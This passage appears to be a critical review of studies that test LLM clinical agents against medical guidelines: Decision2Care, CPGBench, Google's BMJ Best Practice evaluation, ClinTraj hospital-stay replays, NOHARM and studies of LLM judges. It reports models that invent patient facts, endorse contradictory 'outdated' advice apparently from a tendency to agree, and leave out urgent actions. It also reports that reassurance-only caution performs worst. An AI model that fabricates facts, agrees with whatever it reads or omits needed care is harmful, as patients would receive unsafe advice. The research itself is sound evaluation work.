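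Removing the physical examination changed diagnostic accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, even though guidelines put it first. The examination may still matter, because the researchers removed it only after the work-up, when it might already have influenced which tests the agent ordered. Diagnostic accuracy also does not measure whether an examination reveals that a patient needs surgery at once.

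The same method helped to explain errors. After each work-up, the model rated the probability that its own diagnosis was correct. In the 269 cases with a rating of at least 0.70, it was wrong four times, and each error followed a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the model gave that diagnosis without ordering any pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the lipase result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62. The researchers were testing a rule that sends cases below 0.70 to a doctor, so including the missing guideline test would have sent this case for review.

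The researchers set the threshold at 0.70 to keep about half of the cases, so a hospital would have to test it on its own patients first. The rule leaves the other half for doctors to review.

Another way to select cases for review is to assess the evidence instead of the answer. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a second model that rates whether an agent has gathered enough evidence, without seeing the agent's diagnosis or reasoning. If the agent diagnoses cholecystitis without checking the pancreas, a model that hasn't seen the diagnosis may be more likely to detect the omission.

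### Who judged the drug orders

Bao and colleagues also report that Decision2Care's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the first-day care in the hospital's records (88% versus 81%). The three versions of MIRA-v2 scored between 59% and 80%.

An LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, made these judgements. For each patient it received a guideline text, the diagnosis and the full list of orders, and judged each category of drug, such as painkillers or antibiotics. The lists all had the same format and didn't show who had written them, which is a good precaution. But the researchers had written the guideline summaries for diverticulitis and pulmonary embolism themselves, and the comparison covered only 355 patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly. Doctors would need to score a sample of the same orders before anyone could conclude that the agent prescribes better than doctors do.

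Some individual scores suggest problems with how adherence was measured. For nutrition in pancreatitis, the judge rated 9% of Decision2Care's orders and 13% of the hospital's care as adherent. Such low scores for both may mean that the item is too strict or that the drug records don't show the care that patients received.

A separate score counted how many indicated treatments each system ordered. It counted antibiotics as necessary for every patient with diverticulitis, although the guideline that Bao and colleagues cite allows doctors to treat selected uncomplicated cases without them. A system that correctly withheld antibiotics would therefore lose marks. The researchers kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

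### One hospital's records

MIMIC-CDM, MIRA's cases and Decision2Care's diagnostic test all use data from patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Bao and colleagues used records from Stanford only to test predictions of death. Good results in Boston could partly reflect how the hospital's radiologists write their reports, and the American guidelines behind MIMIC-CDM may differ from those elsewhere.

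A replayed record contains results only for tests that doctors ordered at the time. When Decision2Care requested a scan, the report existed in 72% of cases for CT, 63% for ultrasound and 15% for MRI. The rates for guideline tests therefore depend partly on the Boston doctors' choices and understate how often the agent requested the right scan.

Every patient in MIMIC-CDM also had one of the four diseases, so the test cannot show how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone with indigestion. That matters in an emergency department, where most stomach pain has other causes.

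Several diseases have too few patients to conclude much. Decision2Care diagnosed meningitis correctly in every run, but with only nine patients its true accuracy could be as low as about 70%. Running each case five times shows how consistent the agent is but doesn't increase the number of patients.

### The first list of possible diagnoses

A model is unlikely to order the right test for a disease it has not considered. Doctors therefore begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) assessed this stage separately. They tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases that reveal information step by step.

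The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. A model that had left the right disease off its list still received the next set of results, which it might not get in a clinic.

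The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because a model had to select every correct option and no incorrect ones to pass a question. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole question right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). In the study's regression analysis, accuracy on the differential was about 21 points below accuracy on the final diagnosis. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and provided no guidelines or search tools, so current systems with those aids may do better.

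Decision2Care shows a similar pattern on real patients. The correct disease ranked first in 71% of runs with only the history and in 93% after the work-up. The options were limited to 12 diseases and "other", which makes the task easier than listing possible diseases from scratch.

A developer could use such a list to prevent skipped tests. Before the agent gives a final diagnosis, a fixed rule could check whether the chart contains the guideline's test for each disease that remains plausible. In the gallstone pancreatitis case, the rule would have triggered a lipase test if pancreatitis was still considered plausible. The developer would have to set the cut-off for "plausible" carefully, because a low one would send many patients for unnecessary tests.

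## CPGBench: testing models against 32,155 guideline recommendations

The tests on abdominal emergencies used one guideline per disease and checked only steps that a program could recognise. CPGBench, published in March 2026, covers much more of medicine. Tan, Dai and colleagues built it by collecting 3,418 guidelines and splitting them into 32,155 recommendations (*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, 2026).

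The guidelines come from nine countries or regions (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan) and two international bodies, the World Health Organization and the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility. Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany supply 63% of the recommendations, and the United States only 13%.

### From a guideline document to a score

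Tan and colleagues downloaded 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove those that were not true guidelines, such as position papers, and dropped everything published before 2015. GPT-4o then extracted each recommendation along with its strength, the patients it applies to, the recommended action and its goal.

One recommendation is that adults with Down syndrome who have no symptoms of diabetes should have a blood test for type 2 diabetes every three years from the age of 30. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, turns each recommendation into a conversation in which a doctor gives the advice to a patient, and marks the sentence containing the advice.

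The researchers use the conversation for two tests. In the detection test, a model reads the whole conversation with the mark removed, lists any guideline recommendations it finds and names the guideline each one comes from. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model has to write the next reply without being told to follow a guideline.

In the Down syndrome example, the reply tells a patient called Jamie that this is a routine check. It mentions last year's slightly raised cholesterol and proposes blood tests, a physical examination and a plan for screening and vaccination, but does not mention diabetes. GPT-4o, which also acts as the judge, scores the reply 0 against the recommendation. A reply that proposed a diabetes test would probably have scored 1.

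### The scores of eight models

| Model | Recommendations detected | Titles named | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

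Detection ranged from 71.1% to 89.6% and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. Detection is a weak measure of knowledge because the doctor in the conversation has already stated the recommendation, so a model can find it in the text even if the guideline was not in its training data. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed about a third as many. DeepSeek-R1 may have had an extra advantage in detection because it was searching conversations it had written. Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them, but it does not show how much a model knows and fails to use. The adherence scores are still informative on their own.

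Naming the guideline is a better test of memory, and even GPT-5 failed it about 70% of the time. The scoring was fairly strict. In one example, a model named the right committee's colposcopy guidelines but scored 0 because it left out the words "Delivery of Colposcopy Services". Even so, a doctor checking a model's advice should not rely on the reference the model gives from memory.

An LLM classed 6,632 of the recommendations as safety-critical, meaning that leaving them out could cause severe harm within hours or days. It had instructions to count ambiguous recommendations as critical. GPT-5 followed 61.3% of the safety-critical recommendations. All eight models did worse on these than overall, by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points, which is a small drop but in the cases where reliability matters most.

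The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so current models probably do better.

### How far to trust the judge

Fifty-six clinicians rated a sample of 1,500 conversations. They found nearly all at least partly suitable for both tests but noted minor faults in more than half, such as a doctor who did not explain the risks of a treatment.

Clinicians and postgraduate medical students then scored 600 responses for each test. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for detection, 0.62 for titles and 0.70 for adherence. However, the human raters could also choose "partial", which GPT-4o could not, and the kappas exclude every response with that rating. This removed about 44% of the responses in the adherence test. GPT-4o had passed 43% of the excluded responses and failed the rest.

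The human raters judged that about two-fifths of the replies followed the recommendation fully, fewer than a fifth missed it completely, and the rest followed it in part. A model's adherence score therefore depends heavily on how the judge treats partial answers.

The judge could also be too generous. Its instructions allow a reply to pass if it doesn't mention an action that the guideline advises against. In one case, a British guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for advanced melanoma of the eye. GPT-4o, the model being tested, said only that newer therapies such as immunotherapy might be an option. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it passed the reply because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy.

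### When an omission is an error

The adherence test scores only a single reply, so a doctor who first asked Jamie about earlier blood tests and brought up diabetes a minute later would score 0. OpenAI made a similar objection to the triage test of ChatGPT Health.

Tan and colleagues argue that each failure reveals at least one situation in which the model departs from a guideline. This argument is convincing when a reply leaves out adrenaline for a patient having a severe allergic reaction, but less so for a screening test due every three years. The overall scores also give strong and conditional recommendations equal weight. GPT-4o extracted the strength of each recommendation wherever the guideline gave one, so the researchers could report separate scores for the two groups.

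In November 2026, Google researchers published a method that grades omissions by their severity. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) worked from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that condenses guidelines and other evidence into one article per condition. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each article into structured lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, and into a decision tree for treatment, then wrote patient cases for individual branches. In atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, for example, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to the heart, while a stable one can start on drugs.

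The main test has 3,200 cases. For each one, the model writes a full plan with possible diagnoses, tests and treatment, and another Gemini model grades the plan on four levels.

| Grade | Meaning | Plans by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative | 83.1% |
| Minor deviation | Not ideal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring | 7.0% |
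| Moderate deviation | An important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | 9.4% |
| Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign | 0.5% |

This scale is better for judging safety than a single pass mark because it distinguishes a forgotten follow-up test from a dangerous prescription. It also allows valid alternatives, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. In the Google study, newer models scored higher, from 74.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 83.1% cannot be compared with GPT-5's 63.2% on CPGBench because the tasks and scoring differ.

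The grader's reliability is less certain than its 89% agreement with physicians suggests. It gave exactly the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 plans, but physicians had rated 158 of the 200 adherent, so a grader that rated every plan adherent would have reached 79%. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.67, close to that of CPGBench's judge. The grader rated 13 of the 42 plans that physicians marked down as adherent. The researchers had also tuned the grader on the same 200 plans, and the physicians saw an earlier version's grade before giving their own. Gemini models wrote the cases, produced the plans and graded them, which raises the same doubt as the diagnosis scores of guardrailed AMIE.

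The same 200 cases show how much a score like this depends on completeness. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for them without AI, and the grader rated only 50.5% of the plans adherent. Hospital and specialist cases partly explain the low rate, but it was still only 61% for ordinary clinic cases. Major deviations were rare, at 2%, and the physicians lost marks mainly for omissions. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that doctors write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while an LLM can list every test with no extra effort. Some of a model's apparent advantage over doctors may therefore come from writing more complete plans, and following all its suggestions could mean many unnecessary tests.

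After seeing an AI plan, the physicians revised their own, and the share rated adherent rose to 70.0%. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. In one case, a woman had clear signs of an underactive thyroid but no blood results yet. The AI advised starting a full dose of thyroid hormone immediately. The physician refused to start it before the results came back, but added a test for free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as the AI had suggested.

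### Which country's guideline applies

National guidelines conflict over one of the patients in the Google study, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. US guidance recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for nearly everyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. British guidance recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%, so a doctor following it would not start her on the drug.

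BMJ Best Practice has separate US and International editions for some conditions. The researchers compared 82 pairs of articles and wrote 731 cases in which the difference between editions changes the right decision. Each case has a US version and an International version, and the prompt includes the patient's location. Across seven Gemini models, adherence was 11.1 points higher on the US versions.

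Sometimes the models applied US criteria for diagnosis or treatment in plans that used the right local terms, such as the National Health Service or the British emergency number, 999. A reader could easily assume from the wording that the advice was local too. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models learned more from US medical text. This is plausible, but the study did not examine their training data. The gap was also measured only in cases chosen because the guidance differs, so it would be smaller across everyday medicine.

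CPGBench gives some further evidence that a model's origin matters. GPT-5 named the most guideline titles for most countries, but the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better for mainland China. Four of the eight models could not name any guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility.

CPGBench may not always make clear which guideline applies. DeepSeek-R1 had instructions to fit each conversation to the guideline's country, but the part shown to the tested model may not reveal where the patient lives. A model could then lose marks for advice that is correct in another country. Naming the country in every prompt would fix this.

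### When the guideline changes

Much guideline advice stays the same from one edition to the next. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed a guideline published after the model's release. In some, the new guideline had kept an old recommendation, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or older. A high average score can therefore hide failures on the recommendations that have changed.

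Such changes are frequent. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ Best Practice made substantive clinical changes to 140 of the 354 US articles in the Google study (about 40%). One concerned the 2025 American blood pressure guideline, which lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should offer drugs to people with mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%, and replaced the formula for calculating that risk. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% would have received only lifestyle advice under the old rule, but should now be offered a drug as well. On 630 cases built around such updates, the seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% adherence without help.

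In an earlier study, *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can reject outdated advice. For each of 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines, they wrote a contradictory version to stand in for outdated advice. They then built 4,290 patient scenarios from the pairs. GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90% of the time but rejected the "outdated" version only 39.5% of the time.

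This may have less to do with old guidelines than it seems, because the researchers invented the outdated versions, and many may never have appeared in any guideline that GPT-4o learned from. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would produce the same pattern. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice. A chatbot that approves an obsolete treatment plan is dangerous to patients whatever the cause, but if the cause is a tendency to agree, training the model on newer guidelines will not be enough.

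### Retrieval, fine-tuning and version control

One repair is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. It lets a hospital change the guideline without retraining the model. Bergamaschi and colleagues tried several forms on their 3,200 main cases, with these results for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| What the model received besides the case | Adherent plans |
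|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 83.4% |
| Up to five full articles, chosen by the model | 88.9% |
| Sections from up to five articles, chosen by the model | 91.3% |
| The right article in full | 92.4% |
| The right section of the right article | 96.2% |

Web search hardly helped here. It helped more where the model's own knowledge was weakest, adding an average of 4.2 points on the International cases and 4.6 on recently updated advice. Giving the model the correct edition of the article raised adherence much more, by 18.9 points on the International cases (from about 58% to 77%) and by 15.0 points on updated advice. The gap between US and International cases fell from 11.1 to 5.4 points.

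A full article can distract a model because it contains rules for other patients. In one case, a pinched nerve in the lower back had weakened the patient's foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given the relevant section, but usually delayed it when given the full article, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. The results probably somewhat exaggerate the advantage of short sections, since the researchers generated the cases from those same sections.

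The right article is hardest to find before the diagnosis is known. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five articles, it included the right one in 97% of treatment cases but only 56% of cases that asked for possible diagnoses. Retrieval is therefore better at keeping treatment up to date than at correcting a missed diagnosis. Searching again after each test result could help, since the likely diagnosis may have changed.

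The other fix is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. Wu and colleagues trained models to favor current advice over outdated advice, and also tried retrieval and a combination of both. They measured how often each model accepted incompatible pieces of advice.

| Contradiction rate | No repair | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 70% | 43% | 26% |
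| Ministral-8B | 34% | 40% | Lower than 34% | 10% |

Retrieval alone made these two small models contradict themselves more, although it helped most of the others. Combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best for every model that received both. But the fine-tuning and the test drew on the same fixed set of recommendations, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could memorise them. The study doesn't show that the benefit would carry over to a new guideline. Each revision might need another round of training, which would make fine-tuning a poor way to keep up with frequent changes.

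When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models a superseded article, or one from the wrong region, adherence fell below the level the models reached with no article. A hospital that installs a guideline library for retrieval but doesn't keep it up to date could therefore get worse advice than if it had installed none.

Version control guards against this. The hospital labels every guideline with its country, edition and date, removes it from the live library when a new edition replaces it, and records which edition the model used for each answer. An auditor can then tell whether a wrong answer came from an old guideline or from misreading the current one. After every update, staff should rerun cases affected by the change. Neither study tested such a system, but the drop in adherence with the wrong edition is a strong reason to have one.

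### When the patient's record is the obstacle

All the cases so far present the patient's details tidily. Real records are long and repetitive, and a model can apply the right guideline to the wrong facts. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem at a heart centre in Berlin.

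Their 80 patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve by open surgery or through a catheter, a thin tube passed through a blood vessel. European guidelines base the choice on factors such as age, surgical risk and anatomy, and recommend that a team of heart specialists make it. The centre's team had chosen surgery for 24 patients and a catheter for 56.

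The researchers asked nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to make the same choice. In one experiment, the models received the original discharge letters and test reports. In others, they received a short summary that physicians had written from a template, a summary of the guideline, or both.

With the original records alone, kappa for agreement with the heart team ranged from −0.47 to 0.22 across the models, where a negative value means less agreement than chance. With patient summaries and guideline text, the range was −0.02 to 0.63. The best result is respectable, but some models still did no better than chance. These models are now old, and newer ones probably handle long records better.

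Adding the guideline to the original records did not prevent factual errors. The team had chosen surgery for one patient, a 56-year-old man with a very low surgical risk. Google's PaLM 2 recommended a catheter because of his "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had. The model had applied a sensible rule for high-risk patients to facts it had made up, and a reviewer who checked only the rule would have approved the answer.

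Results improved with summaries, but physicians first had to find the relevant facts, which is much of the work that hospitals hope to save. The template also followed the heart team's own form, so the summaries contained the details that the team had considered important. The results were judged against the team's decision, which may sometimes have departed from the guideline for good reasons.

A hospital could have the model fill in such a form and link each entry to the passage in the record that supports it. A doctor would check the entries before anyone used them. When the choice depends on a few measurable facts, an ordinary program could then apply the guideline, much like the flowchart that Roeschl and colleagues built to compare with the LLMs.

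## ClinTraj: auditing every decision before the final diagnosis

CPGBench scores one reply at a time, but a patient in hospital for four days needs a series of decisions, each based on the results available that day. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a preprint released in November 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues examined every decision between admission and discharge. They call their method ClinTraj, short for clinical trajectories.

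### Replaying a hospital stay

The audit covers 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public collection covering several specialties. Software splits each record into dated events and sets one checkpoint at admission and another after each later day's new results. ASCENT cases have no dates, so their written stages serve as checkpoints.

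At each checkpoint, an AI system receives the results so far and its own earlier decisions. It lists possible diagnoses and states which tests and treatment the patient needs and whether they should stay in hospital. It never receives the doctors' opinions or plans. If the timing of a result is unclear, the researchers release it on the latest plausible day. At the last checkpoint, the system gives its final diagnosis.

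Chen and colleagues also gave five models the complete hospital records from the start and asked them to decide as if they were at each checkpoint. In 51% of the decisions before the last checkpoint, the models explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. An LLM judge found at least one unacceptable decision in 89% of these replays, compared with 55% when the models received the results in order. The share of acceptable final diagnoses was almost the same (78% and 77%), so scoring only the diagnosis would have missed the difference.

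A replay can't change what happened to the patient. As in the replayed abdominal emergencies, a test that the real doctors never ordered has no result, and if the system withholds a drug, the next day's record may show that the doctors gave it. The ratings therefore describe harm that could result if someone acted on the system's advice, as clinicians in Kenya sometimes did with harmful recommendations.

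### Two ratings for each decision

The raters divide each decision into parts, such as a diagnosis, a test or a discharge plan, and rate every part on two scales.

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild and easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate, such as a delay that lets the patient get worse |
| 3 | – | Severe, with a risk of death or permanent injury |

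Each decision gets the score of its worst part. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3. They keep the scales separate because an unnecessary blood test can be unacceptable but harmless, while a defensible treatment can carry a real risk.

Suppose a 66-year-old man comes in with chest tightness when he climbs stairs. On the first day the system orders an ECG and a troponin test, which is acceptable and harmless. On the second day he has pain at rest and his ECG has changed, but the system plans to send him home with a statin. That decision might score 0 for validity and 3 for harm. On the third day an angiogram shows a badly narrowed artery and the system correctly diagnoses coronary artery disease, so it would get full marks on a test of the final diagnosis alone.

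The raters work from a rubric for each disease, written by cardiologists for the two hospital sources and by general surgeons for ASCENT. The rubric for chronic coronary disease cites two American guidelines and one European one. Unlike a published guideline, it doesn't label recommendations as strong or conditional, and it gives the likely consequence of each error with a suggested harm score. For example, sending a patient home with unresolved signs of poor blood flow to the heart scores 2 or 3, while a non-urgent delay in reviewing preventive drugs usually scores 0 or 1. The rubric also requires raters to accept reasonable alternatives.

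Such a rubric is better than a guideline for judging danger, but its results do not measure how closely a system follows guidelines. A system could depart from a strong recommendation and still get a "defensible" rating. Chen and colleagues want each hospital's clinicians to approve the rubric before an audit. This would fit the rubric to local practice, but the same system could then get different scores at two hospitals.

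### From a sample to a rate

The study's seven AI systems produced 1,289 replays, each showing how one system handled one case. An LLM judge rated every decision. For a sample of 300 replays, three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision independently, and the median score was used. If they differed widely or disputed a critical action, one of three senior physicians decided.

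The researchers sampled the replays that the judge had flagged at a higher rate, because those most needed checking. A simple average of the sample would therefore exaggerate the problem, so they weighted each sampled replay by the number of replays it represents.

Suppose there are 100 replays, all with acceptable final diagnoses, and the judge flags 20 of them. Clinicians rate 10 of the 20 flagged replays, so each has a weight of 2, and 10 of the 80 unflagged replays, so each has a weight of 8. They find a potentially unsafe decision in 6 of the 10 flagged replays and 2 of the 10 unflagged ones.

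Raw rate = (6 + 2) / 20 = 40%

Weighted rate = (6 × 2 + 2 × 8) / (10 × 2 + 10 × 8) = 28 / 100 = 28%

The real audit excludes replays with an unacceptable final diagnosis from both the numerator and the denominator. Weighting removes the bias, but it can give a few replays a large effect on the rate. One more unsafe replay in the second group would raise the rate from 28% to 36%.

### How often a correct diagnosis hid a dangerous decision

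The table shows the weighted rates among replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

The 55.2% figure for potentially unsafe decisions is not an error rate, because some of those decisions may have been reasonable choices with known risks, such as a blood thinner for a patient who needs one. The 24.8% figure for unacceptable decisions is closer to the share of cases in which a system clearly departed from acceptable practice. The two figures differ by 30 points, so more than half of the hospital replays with a potentially unsafe decision contained no unacceptable one. Severe potential harm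 appeared in 11.3% of the hospital replays with an acceptable diagnosis.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital cases, but 35.2% of those replays included a potentially unsafe decision. Systems can also rank differently on diagnosis than on safety. Google's Gemma 3 reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct diagnoses more often came with a potentially harmful decision. These figures for single systems are less certain than the totals because the researchers estimated them from clinicians' ratings of replays that the judge had put in the same class, regardless of which system produced them.

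The three sources are hard to compare. Data rules prevented the researchers from running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MIMIC-IV, and they ran neither on ASCENT. For the three open models that ran on every source, the hospital rate was 63.6%, which is closer to the MIMIC-IV figure. Longer stays also give a system more chances to go wrong. When the researchers counted only the first two decisions of each hospital stay, the rate was 40.5%. They argue that the result therefore does not depend on length. The 40.5% rate does show that the problem starts early, but the headline figure would clearly be lower for shorter stays.

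The study's biggest gap is that nobody rated the treating doctors' decisions in the same way, so we don't know whether a cardiologist would do better or worse than 35.2%.

### Harm from what systems leave out

Omitted urgent actions made up 42.0% of the failures that clinicians identified in the hospital cases. Settling on a diagnosis too early came second, at 15.0%. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is no text to object to. A decision log like Decision2Care's would help by showing whether the system had evaluated the missing action.

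Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found even more harm by omission. They used 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A system commits a harmful omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and a harmful commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

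The 2025 version tested 31 LLMs. The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in about 22%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. A 2026 revision with newer systems gives similar results. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises them as severe potential harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions causing more than 80% of severe errors.

Part of that high share comes from the rubric. A program that picked actions at random would have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, about 13 points below the models' share. The grading is also strict, because an action that a plan implies but does not state often counts as missing. ClinTraj is fairer in this respect because it counts an omission only if the patient needed the action before the current decision window closed or the system explicitly declined it.

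Still, *IatroBench* (2026), which used a different rubric and had an LLM score the answers, also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it tested. Excessive caution is no solution either, because in NOHARM a reference "model" that only offered reassurance would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any of the LLMs.

Doctors do not necessarily add what is missing from a plan. In the revised NOHARM study, 101 physicians wrote plans for some cases with GPT-5.4 and for others without AI. Their plans scored better with AI, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. Ignoring good advice in this way is the opposite of automation bias, the familiar danger of relying too much on AI.

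### Correcting a system partway through

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps a system return to safe decisions. They stopped each replay at the first decision that the judge had marked as a serious error, gave the system one of several kinds of feedback, and let it continue for two more checkpoints. Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which feedback the system had received.

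| Feedback | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe decision within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection ("reconsider") | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A rejection with no explanation was hardly better than no feedback. This is a concern for any hospital whose doctors can only accept or reject an AI system's output, because a rejection alone doesn't show what was wrong. The correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. It worked about as well in ordinary prose (72.6%) as in a structured form, so a doctor would not need a special template.

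But only 39.6% of the events with a reasoned correction ended safely, meaning that the error was resolved, the next decision was defensible and no new potentially unsafe problem appeared. New problems of this kind were 10.5 percentage points more common after a reasoned correction than after a bare rejection (confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so the effect is probably real but could be small.

Chen and colleagues think that systems keep following a correction after new results make it outdated. For example, a doctor might tell the system to withhold a blood thinner until a scan rules out bleeding, and the system might still withhold it after a clear scan. There is some evidence for this, as claims that the latest results did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a reasoned correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, however, such claims account for less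 than 4 of the 10.5 points. A system that changes its plan also makes more new choices, and some of those will be wrong.

The corrections came from an AI model, and the clinicians rated 72% of them fully valid. A specialist might do better. The clinicians also confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 events, so in the others the system may have been told to correct something that was not an error. These doubtful cases do not account for the main result, because in the 84 confirmed cases the advantage of a reasoned correction was slightly larger (54 points instead of 49) and the increase in new problems was about the same.

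It makes sense for a hospital to have reviewers explain their corrections and then check the system's next decisions. A reviewer could also note which result a correction depends on, so that software can prompt another review if that result changes.

### An LLM judge that found twice as much harm

The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.21. These figures imply that clinicians confirmed about a third of the judge's warnings, and that the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions the clinicians considered unsafe. The judge agreed with the clinicians more closely on final diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.54. Without the clinicians' ratings, the headline figure for the hospital would have been 77% instead of 55%.

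The panel of LLM judges in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) also tended to score more severely than clinicians, which the paper calls desirable. But a hospital that has to check three warnings to find one real problem will soon run out of reviewers' time. LLM judges are not reliably strict, either. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges could barely tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.66, which is a serious weakness if omissions cause most of the harm.

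The NOHARM grader did much better. Its kappa against physicians was 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). This is probably because its task was easier. Physicians had already decided how harmful each action or omission would be, so the grader only had to check whether the plan included it, while ClinTraj's judge had to assess the harm on its own. Evaluators using an LLM for grading should probably have experts rate the harm in advance and leave the matching to the LLM.

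Using several judges may not solve the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes replacing physicians' harm ratings with a jury of LLMs. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which such juries only slightly improved agreement with clinicians, and it recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on every criterion. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) supports that advice. The best commercial model matched physicians on some of the five tasks, but no unmodified model matched them on all five, and the commercial models gave different scores to the same answers under the same rubric.

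The clinicians are not a firm standard either. Among ClinTraj's annotators, agreement on the harm scale was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In a pilot where all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors, kappa was 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate and only 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable, though Chen and colleagues emphasise the disagreement about harm.

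Taking the middle of three scores and referring wide disagreements to a senior physician makes the ratings steadier, but a different group of clinicians might still have arrived at a rate well above or below 55.2%. The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty because they reflect only which replays were sampled. The three senior physicians were also among the paper's authors and had helped define the criteria, so the standard was not independent of the study.

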